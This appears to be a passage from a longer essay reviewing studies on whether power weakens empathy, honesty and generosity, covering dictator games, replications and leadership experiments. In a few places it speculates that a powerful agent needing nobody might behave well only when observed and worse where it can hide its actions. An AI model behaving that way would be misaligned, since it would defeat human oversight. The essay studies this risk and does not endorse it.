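In an ordinary dictator game, the dictator can only choose how much to give, while people with real power can usually also take what others have. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 that she could share. In the ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, the share who gave fell to 35%. When they could take up to $5, it fell to 10%, and the median dictator took $4.50.

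The drop to 35% is especially hard to explain if dictators give because they care about the recipient. Someone who wants a stranger to have $2 more can still give him $2 when she could also take $1 from him. List's explanation is that the available choices change what counts as decent. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst a dictator can do, but restrained when she could have taken a dollar. Nicholas Bardsley had found a similar drop in an earlier experiment. Engel's analysis showed no significant effect of letting dictators take money, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014 and found a substantial one.

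*Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) found a similar result with students in the Czech Republic. The share of dictators who gave fell from 64% to 42% when they could also take. In another version, where recipients first chose whether to enter the game, the share fell only from 50% to 43%, but the samples were too small to show that this choice made the difference. Recipients who chose to enter a game in which the dictator could take from them deliberately put themselves at her mercy, yet dictators treated them no better than recipients entered at random.

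Yet dictators do not always take what they can. List repeated his $5 version with money both players had earned by sorting letters for a charity for half an hour. Two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of 47 took. In *Taking games*, Flage (2025) combined 39 experiments and found that dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when choosing how much to take, compared with 27.5% when choosing how much to give. People seem reluctant to take money that already belongs to someone else, though adding an option to take makes them less willing to give away their own.

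These results count against Hume's prediction that rules of property would not protect his weaker creatures, since most of List's dictators respected the earnings of people who could do nothing to them. But the recipients were fellow students, and the dictators had learned to respect property among people who could object. They could not have learned this from creatures as weak as Hume's.

### What small gifts between strangers can and cannot show

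The dictator games support the part of the first premise about being noticed more than the part about having something withheld. Dana's recipients could withhold only their good opinion of an anonymous stranger, and more than a quarter of the dictators gave up a dollar to avoid losing it. For people like these, immunity from punishment would not be enough to switch off the approval drive, but concealment might. An agent that cared about appearances in this way would also have a reason to seek concealment, as the students who paid to leave did.

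The games are a much weaker test of sympathy. The recipients were not hungry or in pain, and they went home no worse off than if they had not taken part, except in the versions where dictators could take from them. Someone who keeps $10 from a comfortable student might still give up far more to save a person from drowning. Because the sums are small, the games could also overstate how fair people would be with more at stake. A person who gives up $3 to feel decent might not give up great power.

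The dictators were also not powerful in any ordinary sense. A student who controls $10 is still following an experimenter's instructions, and she depends on the people around her as soon as she leaves the room. Experiments that give participants power over several other people come somewhat closer to real power, but they too last an hour or so. If honesty and fairness are habits that fade when they are no longer rewarded, an hour is too short for anyone to lose them.

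## Whether power weakens perspective-taking and empathy

Lasting power might weaken sympathy as well as habits of honesty, as predicted in the third premise of the pessimistic argument. Psychologists have tested milder versions of this prediction, mostly on students. They often summarize the results as "power reduces empathy", but "empathy" covers several things that can fail separately.

Suppose the head of a hospital ward announces a new rota, and a junior nurse leaves the meeting close to tears. The head's response could involve any of these:

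- Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. The head realises that nobody had warned the nurse about the change.
- Accuracy in reading emotions is recognising what another person feels. The head can tell that the nurse is upset and not just tired.
- Empathic concern is caring about another's distress, as distinct from recognising it or catching it. The head minds that the nurse is unhappy.
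- The wish to connect is the desire to be on close terms with someone. The head would like to get to know the nurse.

A swindler needs to know what his victims believe and feel, but concern for them would hinder him. If power damaged only an agent's understanding of others, the agent would make clumsy mistakes but still mean well. If power damaged only its concern for them, the agent could understand everyone perfectly and not care what happened to them.

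### An E on the forehead

Much of the case that power weakens perspective-taking comes from Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). They made some participants feel powerful by asking them to write about a time when they had power over somebody else. Others wrote about a time when somebody had power over them.

In the first experiment, participants then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. An E that reads correctly from the participant's side looks backwards to anyone facing them, so its direction shows whose view came to mind first. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew the E to read correctly from their own side, compared with 12% of those who had recalled lacking it.

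The next two experiments tested whether people allow for what others do not know. In one, students imagined going with a colleague to a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The meal was bad, and the colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous". The students knew that the colleague was being sarcastic, but the friend had no way to tell. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm.

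In another experiment, participants who had recalled having power were worse than a control group at judging emotions from other people's expressions. In a study without a recall exercise, people who scored higher on measures of power scored lower on measures of perspective-taking.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with students at 20 North American universities and colleges and an additional group online. Participants rated how sincere they expected the friend to find the email, so a lower rating below means they expected the friend to detect more sarcasm. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group.

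| Experiment | Participants | Average after recalling power | Average after recalling lack of power | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galinsky and colleagues | 42 | 3.74 | 4.84 | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.41) |
| Ebersole and colleagues | 2,969 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |

Suppose one person is picked at random from each group. If d is 0.77, the person who recalled having power will give the lower rating about 71% of the time. If d is 0.10, the highest value in the replication's interval, that falls to about 53%, close to the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ.

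The original experiment was too small to measure a modest effect. With about 21 students in each group, a difference was statistically significant only if d was at least about 0.62, so a much smaller effect could have produced a significant result only if chance had exaggerated it. Carelessness among the new participants probably doesn't explain the failure, because the same people showed a large effect on a classic test in which they named the colours of words that spelled out different colours.

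The average after recalling power was almost the same in both experiments. Nearly all the change came from the students who recalled being powerless, who allowed for the friend's ignorance in 2006 but not in the replication. The two experiments used different students, so this comparison is loose. But it points to a weakness in any experiment that compares only recalled power with recalled powerlessness. Even if the difference between the groups is reliable, it might arise because feeling powerless makes people think more carefully about other minds, while feeling powerful has no effect.

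Ebersole and colleagues did not repeat the forehead test, but Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) did in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. They ran it in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain. The results leaned in the predicted direction among the online Americans but not in the other two groups. The pooled odds ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that recalling power made no difference. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the groups are compared the other way round. Both are far outside the interval, so the original experiment very probably overstated any effect, though a small one remains possible.

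### Why remembering power is a poor substitute for having it

These replications count against the 2006 findings, but they are weaker evidence about power in Emerson's sense, which rests on other people's dependence. A student who spends a few minutes writing about the summer she ran a children's camp does not make anyone more dependent on her.

The exercise doesn't always make people feel powerful either. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova et al., 2015) used it to test whether feeling powerful improves people's golf. In the first experiment, 73 students wrote for three minutes about either a time they felt powerful or an ordinary encounter from the day before. Independent raters scored the essays about feeling powerful at 5.4 out of 8 for power and the others at 1.3, so the students had clearly followed instructions. But the two groups gave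 similar ratings of how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, averaging 3.5 and 3.3 out of 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. A second experiment did find a clear difference, 3.9 against 3.2.

*The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (Ma, Wu and Zhang, 2019) had a similar problem. After the recall exercise, the high-power group rated its own sense of power at 4.7 out of 7, and the low-power group rated its own at 4.0. How powerful an essay seemed to the raters barely correlated with how powerful its writer felt.

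*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies of whether people who feel powerful care less about their reputations. In two of them, the standard exercises failed to change participants' sense of power. A modified recall exercise worked in the third, but participants who felt more powerful showed no sign of caring less about their reputations. The study produced only a passing feeling of power, but it suggests that such a feeling does not switch off the approval drive.

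Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), who support the recall method, argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that it works better when the memory comes easily, which could explain the failures. Someone who struggles to think of a time when he had power may conclude that he seldom has any. Ebersole and colleagues found no effect even among people who wrote longer essays, but essay length is a crude measure of how easily a memory came. If Lammers and colleagues are right, some failed replications are uninformative, and the successful experiments are harder to interpret because their results depend partly on the participants' memories.

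A failed recall experiment therefore removes one reason to think that a dictator or a billionaire no longer sees things from other people's point of view, but it cannot show that they still do.

### Reading other people's emotions

In 2015 Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana-Maria Latu published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on whether people of higher rank read others more or less accurately. They counted power, status, social class and a dominant personality as kinds of rank. High rank did not consistently go with low accuracy, as it should have if power made people blind to others' feelings.

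People of higher social class did better on standard tests of interpreting faces, voices or gestures, which have known right answers. People whom experimenters had put in a superior position were better at remembering what others said. People with dominant personalities were neither more nor less accurate overall, but accuracy was higher among those whose dominance was responsible and considerate and lower among those whose dominance was selfish or aggressive.

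Only the studies of live conversation found that people in the superior position read the other person less accurately, and Hall and her colleagues doubted this result because of problems with the methods. One difficulty with any live conversation is that accuracy depends on both people, so a boss can look insensitive because a worker hides her irritation.

Other reviewers give more weight to the studies that found a deficit. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023) cites experiments in which powerful participants were worse at recognising emotion from faces and tones of voice. Ma and colleagues, who also discuss studies on both sides, cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between power and emotion measures was 0.07, so power accounted for about half of one percent of the differences between people on those measures.

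In experiments by the psychologist Sara Snodgrass, subordinates judged what their bosses thought of them more accurately than bosses judged what their subordinates thought of them, but bosses were better at judging how their subordinates saw themselves. This pattern makes sense if people pay attention to what they need to know. A worker's prospects depend on the boss's opinion of her, while the boss needs to know whether the worker feels up to the job. A boss could therefore understand his staff well and still have a poor idea of how they regard him, which is what an approval drive responds to.

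These tests also don't measure whether people notice others' feelings without being prompted. A psychologist who shows a manager a photograph and asks what the person feels has directed the manager's attention to that person. Nobody does this at work, where a manager who would score full marks on the test may walk past a crying colleague without looking.

### Listening to someone's pain

In *Power, distress, and compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) studied a situation closer to that of the ward and the nurse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Power and Compassion Mutually Exclusive?* describes the design. Undergraduates first filled in questionnaires about their personal sense of power. The researchers then paired them at random, and each told the other about an event that had caused real suffering. Afterwards the students rated their emotions. The researchers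 also used electrocardiograms, which record the heartbeat, to measure how strongly the listeners' bodies were regulating their emotions.

Van Kleef and colleagues expected powerful people to feel less, based on a theory that power makes people pursue rewards and lowers their inhibitions. Listeners with a higher sense of power did feel less distress and less compassion at their partners' suffering, and their heartbeats showed more of the pattern that goes with calming oneself. The drop in compassion is the worrying result, because compassion is close to what researchers call empathic concern. Less distress alone would not be worrying, since a paramedic who stays calm may help more than one who panics.

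The powerful listeners were less motivated to form a relationship with their partners, and Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that this probably explained the listeners' weaker feelings. These listeners had started out in a similar mood to the others and were no worse at recognising what their partners felt.

The study's strengths are that the suffering was real and the partners were face to face. But the researchers measured the participants' sense of power rather than assigning it, so they could not tell whether feeling powerful makes people less responsive. People who are less easily upset may instead come to feel powerful, or having many friends may cause both the sense of power and the lack of interest in making a new one. The last possibility fits Baumeister and Leary's claim that the need to belong can be satisfied. The listeners also had no power over their partners, who were fellow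 students and could have walked out. The result concerns people who generally feel powerful, and it is only indirect evidence about how people treat those at their mercy.

In *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, Luo and Schnall (2023) also found across five studies that powerful participants had less empathy for other people's pain, though the strength of the effect varied with personality. They suggest that power dulls empathy much as it dulls a person's own pain. Their conference summary gives no effect sizes, so the effect could be small.

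### What brain activity adds

People asked about their compassion may report what they think they ought to feel, so several research groups have measured brain activity.

In 2014 Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi studied motor resonance, the tendency of similar brain pathways to become active when a person acts and when they watch someone else act. After an exercise that made participants feel more or less powerful, the researchers used magnetic pulses to test how readily the motor cortex responded while participants watched another person's actions. *On power and its corrupting effects* reports that the high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group. Motor resonance might contribute to sharing other people's feelings, but the experiment measured a response to movement, which can occur without concern for the person moving.

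Ma and colleagues measured something closer to concern. They recorded the brain's electrical activity in 38 students who looked at photographs of hands and feet, some of them in painful situations. The painful photographs changed two of the signals that researchers associate with empathy. These changes were about the same size in students who had recalled having power and in those who had recalled lacking it, and the two groups rated the pain about equally. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that even found a stronger response to painful photographs after people recalled having power.

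Caspar and colleagues gave participants a small amount of real power. Each person lay in a brain scanner and could earn a little money by ordering a real, mildly painful electric shock to another participant, whose hand could be seen twitching on live video. In some rounds the person in the scanner was a commander, free to order the shock or not. In others she was an intermediary, who had to pass on the experimenter's order. Another person pressed the final button in the intermediary rounds, and either another person or a simple machine pressed it in the commander rounds.

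Activity in brain regions associated with empathy was equally low in commanders and intermediaries. It was higher in people who had pressed the button themselves in an earlier experiment with the same timing. Leaving the act to someone else apparently reduced this activity, while having the power to decide made no measurable difference. If this is right, power could weaken concern without changing anyone's character, because powerful people can hand unpleasant work to others, as when a landlord sends an agent to evict a family.

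The comparison has two weaknesses. It compares the participants with different people from an earlier study. The researchers also had to exclude 12 of their 40 participants from the brain analysis because they had ordered too few shocks for reliable measurements, and some of those 12 may have cared most about the victim. The results therefore describe people who were willing to hurt a stranger repeatedly for small sums, and are little evidence of how power affects everyone else.

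### Why dependence might create closeness

Magee and Smith, in *The social distance theory of power* (2013), offer an explanation that connects these findings to Emerson's account of power. They propose that when two people depend on each other unequally, the one who depends less has more power and feels more distant than the other does.

If a tenancy ends, the tenant loses her home, but a landlord with forty flats loses only a fortieth of his rent. She therefore has good reason to know what he is like, whether he is in a bad mood and what he thinks of her, while he may not remember her name. Magee and Smith predict that someone in his position will compare himself less with others, be harder to influence, think less about what others are thinking and respond less to their emotions.

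This explains why van Kleef's listeners could read their partners' feelings and still be less moved by them. It also fits Snodgrass's finding about bosses and subordinates. The theory implies that power mainly changes what people want to know and whom they want to be close to, and does not change their abilities.

Magee and Smith also argue that feeling distant from others makes powerful people think more abstractly, which affects how they choose and pursue goals. Here they rely on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in more abstract terms. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with larger samples, totaling 6,513 people, and 19 failed to replicate. This undermines the claim about abstract thinking but not the link between dependence and closeness, which does not require the powerful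 to think abstractly.

People with little power may also withdraw from others, which complicates the theory. *It's Lonely at the Bottom (Too)* (2019) extends the theory to employees who feel powerless and connects that feeling with social closeness and withdrawal. If powerless people do pull away, then people do not always grow closer to those they need. For example, a tenant who is afraid of her landlord may study his moods and avoid him whenever she can.

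The theory's prediction for overwhelming power depends on what counts as dependence. If only money, food and safety count, an agent that can supply all of these for itself would feel as distant from people as possible. If the need for company also counts, an agent with a working drive to belong would stay close to its few companions, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to feel close to anyone else.

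### Inability or lack of interest

Little evidence remains that power makes people bad at perspective-taking, at least in experiments where people spend a few minutes remembering a time they had power. No comparable experiment has tested people who have held great power for years. The evidence that power makes people worse at reading emotions is even weaker, because the pooled results include effects in both directions and the average effect is close to zero.

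Reduced concern has better support, from van Kleef's study of conversations and from Luo and Schnall, but its link to power is probably modest and may not be causal. The most plausible explanation is that powerful people have less desire to connect with others. That explanation rests mainly on one study of students and a theory that fits it, so it deserves cautious acceptance.

This result is more worrying than plain insensitivity would have been, because training could correct a powerful agent that misread people. It would do much less for one that read them correctly but had little wish to be close to them. Byrnes observes that sympathy itself tempts people to look away from suffering. Ordinary people often have a practical reason not to, because the sufferer is a colleague, neighbour or customer whom they will soon need. The ward head who ignores the nurse may find herself short of staff.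 An agent that needed nobody would not have this reason to pay attention to anyone's suffering.

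## Whether power makes people more selfish

People who feel little for others can still treat them well out of habit or principle, so the evidence on empathy is not enough to tell us how powerful people behave. Psychologists and economists have studied their behavior more directly by giving people power over others' money, work or punishment. Power made people more selfish in some experiments and kinder in others, depending partly on who was watching.

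### Acting more freely

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory of power. According to the theory, people with power pay more attention to rewards, feel better, think more automatically and act on their impulses. People without it pay more attention to threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. For example, a junior clerk who finds a meeting pointless will probably sit through it, because annoying her manager could hurt her chances of promotion, while a manager who finds it pointless can end it.

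*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tested these predictions on 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants. The results supported the theory well. Power was more strongly linked to pursuing rewards than to reduced caution, and it seemed to change behaviour mainly by changing how people felt.

Acting freely does not always mean acting selfishly. A manager who ends a meeting on impulse might also give a struggling employee a week off on impulse. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) includes a separate meta-analysis that distinguished harmful behaviour from harmless and helpful behaviour.

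| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits oneself without harming others | Speaking up, innovating | 0.21 |
| Benefits oneself by harming others or breaking rules | Cheating, aggression, corruption | 0.19 |
| Benefits others | Helping, donating, trusting | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Withdraws | Silence, avoidance, submission | −0.24 |

People with more power do somewhat more harm and help about as much as anyone else. The link with harm is weak, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how much harm people do.

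Most of these samples measured how powerful people felt rather than the positions they held. In the first two rows combined, the correlation was 0.23 for felt power but only 0.09 for rank or office. Much of the evidence may therefore be about confidence. Confident people may also feel powerful because they already do as they like.

### Generosity in front of an audience

The approval drive gives people a reason to be generous when others can see them. The evidence suggests that an audience matters more to powerful people than to others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if power weakened that drive.

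*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effect sizes from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. State power here means a temporary sense of power that researchers produce in an experiment, for example by asking people to recall a time when they felt powerful or by giving them a powerful role. Overall, it had no significant effect on prosocial behaviour. Assigning a role had no clearer effect than asking for a memory, so weak memory exercises alone do not explain this result.

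The average combines very different results for visible and hidden behaviour. Power made people more prosocial when others could see what they did (g = 0.75, from 10 effect sizes) and less prosocial when nobody could, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (g = −0.37, from 13 effect sizes). The measure g works like d, so a random person from the high-power group will be more generous than a random person from the low-power group about 70% of the time when others can see and about 40% of the time when they can't.

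The figure for visible behaviour is probably too high. Four of the ten effect sizes, including the three largest, appear to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once from an unpublished manuscript and once from a published article. The other six are all positive and average about 0.6. All 23 effect sizes for visible and hidden behaviour come from samples that Zhu and colleagues class as Eastern, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

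Another difficulty is that half of the visible effect sizes come from experiments that appealed to the helper's own interests, while only one of the hidden ones does. Dong and Bavik, in an experiment that Zhu and colleagues include, varied both things, with only about 20 people in each group:

| Appeal | Effect of power in public (g) | Effect of power in private (g) |
|---|---|---|
| To other people's needs | 1.04 | −0.16 |
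| To the helper's own interests | 0.70 | 1.18 |

In this experiment, people who felt powerful were more helpful whenever they had something to gain, including being seen to help.

Power therefore does not seem to remove the wish for approval, which agrees with the experiments in which people who felt powerful cared about their reputations as much as anyone else. But power may weaken the motive to be kind when nobody will know. An agent with these motives would behave well in public and worse wherever it could hide its actions.

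### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century historian, wrote that power tends to corrupt. On this view, power makes people want more for themselves or mind less about harming others. Another view is that power reveals people's existing motives by freeing them to act on them, so a generous person would do more good with power and a greedy person would do more harm. The difference matters to anyone choosing the motives of a powerful agent, because good initial motives would be enough if power only reveals motives, but not if it corrupts them.

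Experiments that compare different kinds of people support the second view. In 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh studied communal people, who respond to what others need, and exchange-minded people, who expect something back for what they give. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports that communal people acted more responsibly when they had power, for example by dividing work more fairly. Exchange-minded people with power were more likely to serve themselves.

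DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a similar difference for moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's view of herself. People with a weak moral identity were more prone to self-interest when they had power, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues note in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). This result gives optimists some encouragement, because moral identity resembles the pride in one's virtues that they rely on.

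*The effects of power on prosocial outcomes* proposes that people with power rely more on whatever they are currently thinking, so kind thoughts lead to kinder behaviour and hostile thoughts to more hostile behaviour. But what someone is thinking depends on the situation as well as on her character, so the behaviour that power brings out may reflect a passing mood. For example, a manager who has just read a thank-you letter from an employee may approve a request for leave, but refuse the same request an hour later, after an argument.

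Scholl and colleagues found that a small shift in attention, from oneself to someone else, made people see power more as a responsibility. They asked 76 students to write about something good that had happened either to themselves or to someone they knew. The students then imagined organising a large sports event and making decisions that affected the athletes, such as whether to require drug tests. Those who had written about someone else rated their feeling of responsibility at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those who had written about themselves.

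In a second experiment, 85 students did the same writing exercise and then imagined being either a manager or an assistant. Managers felt much more responsible than assistants when the students had written about someone else, but when they had written about themselves, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These were feelings about an imaginary job, so nobody had anything to lose by being responsible. Still, the results suggest that the same person can treat power as a licence or a duty, depending on whom she has been thinking about.

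If power mainly reveals the character people already have, it matters who gets it. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than social power did. Dominant people are also likely to seek power, so dishonesty among the powerful does not prove that power made them dishonest. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

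### Leaders who could take more

The Stanford prison experiment, the best-known study to assign people power at random, is poor evidence that power makes people more selfish. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and he stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. But Zimbardo had told the guards beforehand to make the prisoners feel powerless, and one of his assistants urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. Guards who behaved cruelly may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also had no comparison group of guards without those instructions.

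Bendahan and colleagues gave students in Switzerland real power over other students' money. In their first experiment, they picked 162 leaders at random and let each make one anonymous decision. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to raise the followers' total by 20, or gain 50 by lowering their total by 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by lowering the total by 180. Both selfish options took more from the followers than they gave the leader. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would choose one of them.

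| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% said a leader should choose the selfish option. After hearing this result, 168 of the students became leaders and made five decisions in each of three stages. For 96 of them, nothing changed between stages. The other 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and an extra selfish option in the third. The default in each stage was 100 points for the leader and 70 for each follower.

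| Stage | Most selfish option for leaders who gained power | Chance of choosing selfishly all five times: leaders who gained power | Chance of choosing selfishly all five times: other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader 150, one follower 10 | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | Leader 150, three followers 50 each | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | Leader 250, three followers 10 each | 39% | 15% |

Many leaders acted against their stated standards. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those without extra power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

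The leaders had also filled in a personality questionnaire before the game. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their selfish choices increased just as much as other leaders' once they gained power. This counts against the view that power only reveals the character people already have, because on that view the honest leaders' selfish choices should have increased less.

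Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, which the researchers measured from saliva. Mead (2018) proposed that narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, explains such results. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told each of 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test. The researchers then made half the participants the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and gave the other half equal control. They concluded that power corrupts by inflating narcissism.

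But the leaders' behaviour in Bendahan's experiments has a simpler explanation. When a leader took 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. A leader who refused to leave anyone with 10 points might not mind leaving three people with 50 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare the leaders to officials who steal a little from each taxpayer.

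The extra option also tripled what a leader could gain. Someone who turned down 50 points in the second stage and took 150 in the third may have been willing to take 150 all along. A worse option can also make a moderately selfish one look decent by comparison, as List found with dictators who could take money. The experiments therefore show that people with more power behave more selfishly, but not that power changed what they cared about.

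### A punisher whom nobody can punish

In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) kept the temptation the same and varied how much harm the powerful could do. They put 384 people in Germany into groups of four for 30 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid half a token to each of the four players, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor money. Only one player in each group, chosen at random, could punish the others, which he did by taking away their earnings at no cost to himself.

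If all four players contribute everything, each receives 0.5 × 80 = 40 tokens. If the punisher keeps his 20 tokens and the other three contribute theirs for fear of punishment, he receives 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, which is 10 more than if he had contributed too, and each of the others receives 30.

Hoeft and Mill called it abuse when a punisher punished someone who had contributed more than he had. Of the 96 punishers, 83% did this at least once. Punishers contributed an average of 9.4 tokens a round, while the others contributed 16.2. This gap may not mean that power changed the punishers' characters, because punishment made the other players contribute more and only the punisher did not have to fear it.

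Comparing weak and strong punishers shows the effect of greater power more clearly. Weak punishers could take away up to 30 tokens a round, already enough to make keeping one's tokens pointless. Strong ones could take away 120, enough to leave everyone else with nothing. The extra 90 tokens gave a selfish punisher no strategic advantage. Yet when the other players could not see what punishers contributed, the gap between what punishers demanded and what they gave widened by about 0.17 tokens a round for strong punishers and 0.07 for weak ones, or roughly five and two tokens over the whole game. This is better evidence of corruption than the leadership experiments provide, though strong punishers did not abuse their position significantly more often overall.

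In half of the groups, everyone could see what each player had contributed. Hoeft and Mill expected this to restrain strong punishers less than weak ones, because power should make people care less about moral disapproval. They found the opposite:

| | Average gap when contributions were hidden | Average gap when contributions were visible |
|---|---|---|
| Weak punishers | 7.2 tokens | 5.8 tokens (could be chance) |
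| Strong punishers | 8.5 tokens | 4.0 tokens |

Half of the strong punishers contributed everything when others could see them, compared with 22% when others could not. The other players could not punish them even when they could see them, so the difference probably came from shame, guilt, concern for their reputations or a similar motive. However, the experiment does not distinguish between these motives, and it lasted only an hour and a half.

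Hoeft and Mill suggest that people with extreme power may be more likely to see it as a responsibility. They cite an experiment by Handgraaf and colleagues in which people bargained selfishly with weaker partners but not with completely powerless ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Forsythe and colleagues that people offer less to someone who cannot refuse. Perhaps a partner with a little power still seems like an opponent, while a helpless one seems to need looking after. If so, going from great to overwhelming power might make people kinder. But Hoeft and Mill's own result needs replication, because each version of their game had only 24 punishers and the result contradicted their prediction.

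### Helping people at the cost of one's reputation

Being seen made the strong punishers behave more fairly, but an audience can also discourage people from helping. A teacher who reports a popular football coach for hurting a pupil may lose half her friends, so she may keep quiet if she cares a lot about their opinion.

*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (Hadar, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) examines helpful acts that don't raise a person's status and may lower it. In experiments with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or provide help in ways that harmed their reputations. In one experiment, they were also more willing to help than people in low-power or low-status roles.

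The difference makes sense if people protect whatever their position depends on. High status depends on other people's respect, so an unpopular act puts a high-status person's whole position at risk. A head teacher who controls the school's budget and appointments can report the coach and keep her job even if the staff resent it. In a study of 1,135 people, Hadar and colleagues also found that those with higher status on Twitter took longer to speak up for prosocial causes. That is only a correlation, but it fits the same explanation.

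In a further study by Hadar and colleagues, 150 people played an anonymous dictator game, so no reputations were at stake. People who felt more powerful gave more, and people who felt they had more status gave less. The finding on power conflicts with Zhu's pooled result that power tends to reduce generosity when others can't see it. But Hadar and colleagues measured how powerful people felt and did not assign them power, so generous people may simply have felt more powerful. Neither result is strong enough to refute the other.

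Powerful people may be less helpful when they feel that others do not respect them. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* describes a survey of 78 employees and an experiment with 142 people, in which a lack of status made powerful people less helpful but made no difference to people without power. These studies were small, but they suggest that powerful people still care whether others respect them.

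Caring less about other people's opinions can therefore lead to good or bad behaviour, depending on what those people approve of and what else the person wants. A head teacher who does not mind disapproval will protect the pupil if they care about him, or the coach if they care mostly about winning matches. Even real concern for others does not make this indifference safe, as Byrnes's example of the antidepressant in a friend's drink suggests. A powerful agent that felt sympathy but did not mind being hated might report the coach and drug the friend for the same reason.

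## What the record of rulers shows

Kings and dictators have held power over millions of people for decades, far longer than any experiment lasts, and many of them have behaved terribly. Lord Acton famously wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

Acton wrote this on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy, in a letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. The two men were arguing about how historians should judge the dead. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton had published Acton's critical review of Creighton's history in a journal he edited, but objected to it in private. Acton complained that Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, although popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had founded the Inquisition. He rejected the idea that historians should presume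 popes and kings innocent. He thought that historians should, if anything, presume guilt, and more strongly the more power a ruler had, because no court had been able to try such people.

Acton gave examples but no systematic evidence. He wrote that Elizabeth I had reportedly asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III had ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. In a list of rules for historians, he also wrote that the final judgement on a person depends on their worst action. Rulers are likely to come out badly by that standard. A king can order a massacre, so his worst action will usually be worse than a shopkeeper's, even if the two have identical characters.

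Acton's letter makes separate claims about who becomes powerful and what power does to them. He thought that great men were almost always bad men, even when they had only influence, and that authority tended to make them worse. He also wrote that goodness had usually needed support from a person's surroundings, because conscience had rarely been enough by itself. Byrnes's pessimist makes much the same prediction about pride in one's virtues.

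### Four explanations of bad rule

At least four things could make rulers cruel or greedy:

- Selection: ruthless people are better at winning power.
- Corruption: power changes rulers' motives.
- Release: power lets rulers act on motives they already had.
- Fear: rulers cannot tell who is plotting against them, so they use terror to stay safe.

These explanations can all be true of one person. Stalin, for instance, may have beaten his rivals because he was ruthless, become more ruthless in office, and seen plots everywhere. But the explanations predict different patterns in history and have different implications for an agent that nobody could threaten.

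| Explanation | What history should show | What it implies for an agent with no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who inherit power behave better than people who fight for it | Its behaviour depends on how it came to be powerful |
| Corruption | A ruler gets worse over time even if the checks on him stay the same | It would probably get worse |
| Release | A ruler's behaviour changes when the checks change, and changes back when they return | It would do whatever it already wanted to do |
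| Fear | Rulers are cruellest when they feel most in danger | It would have no reason to use terror |

### One man, two countries

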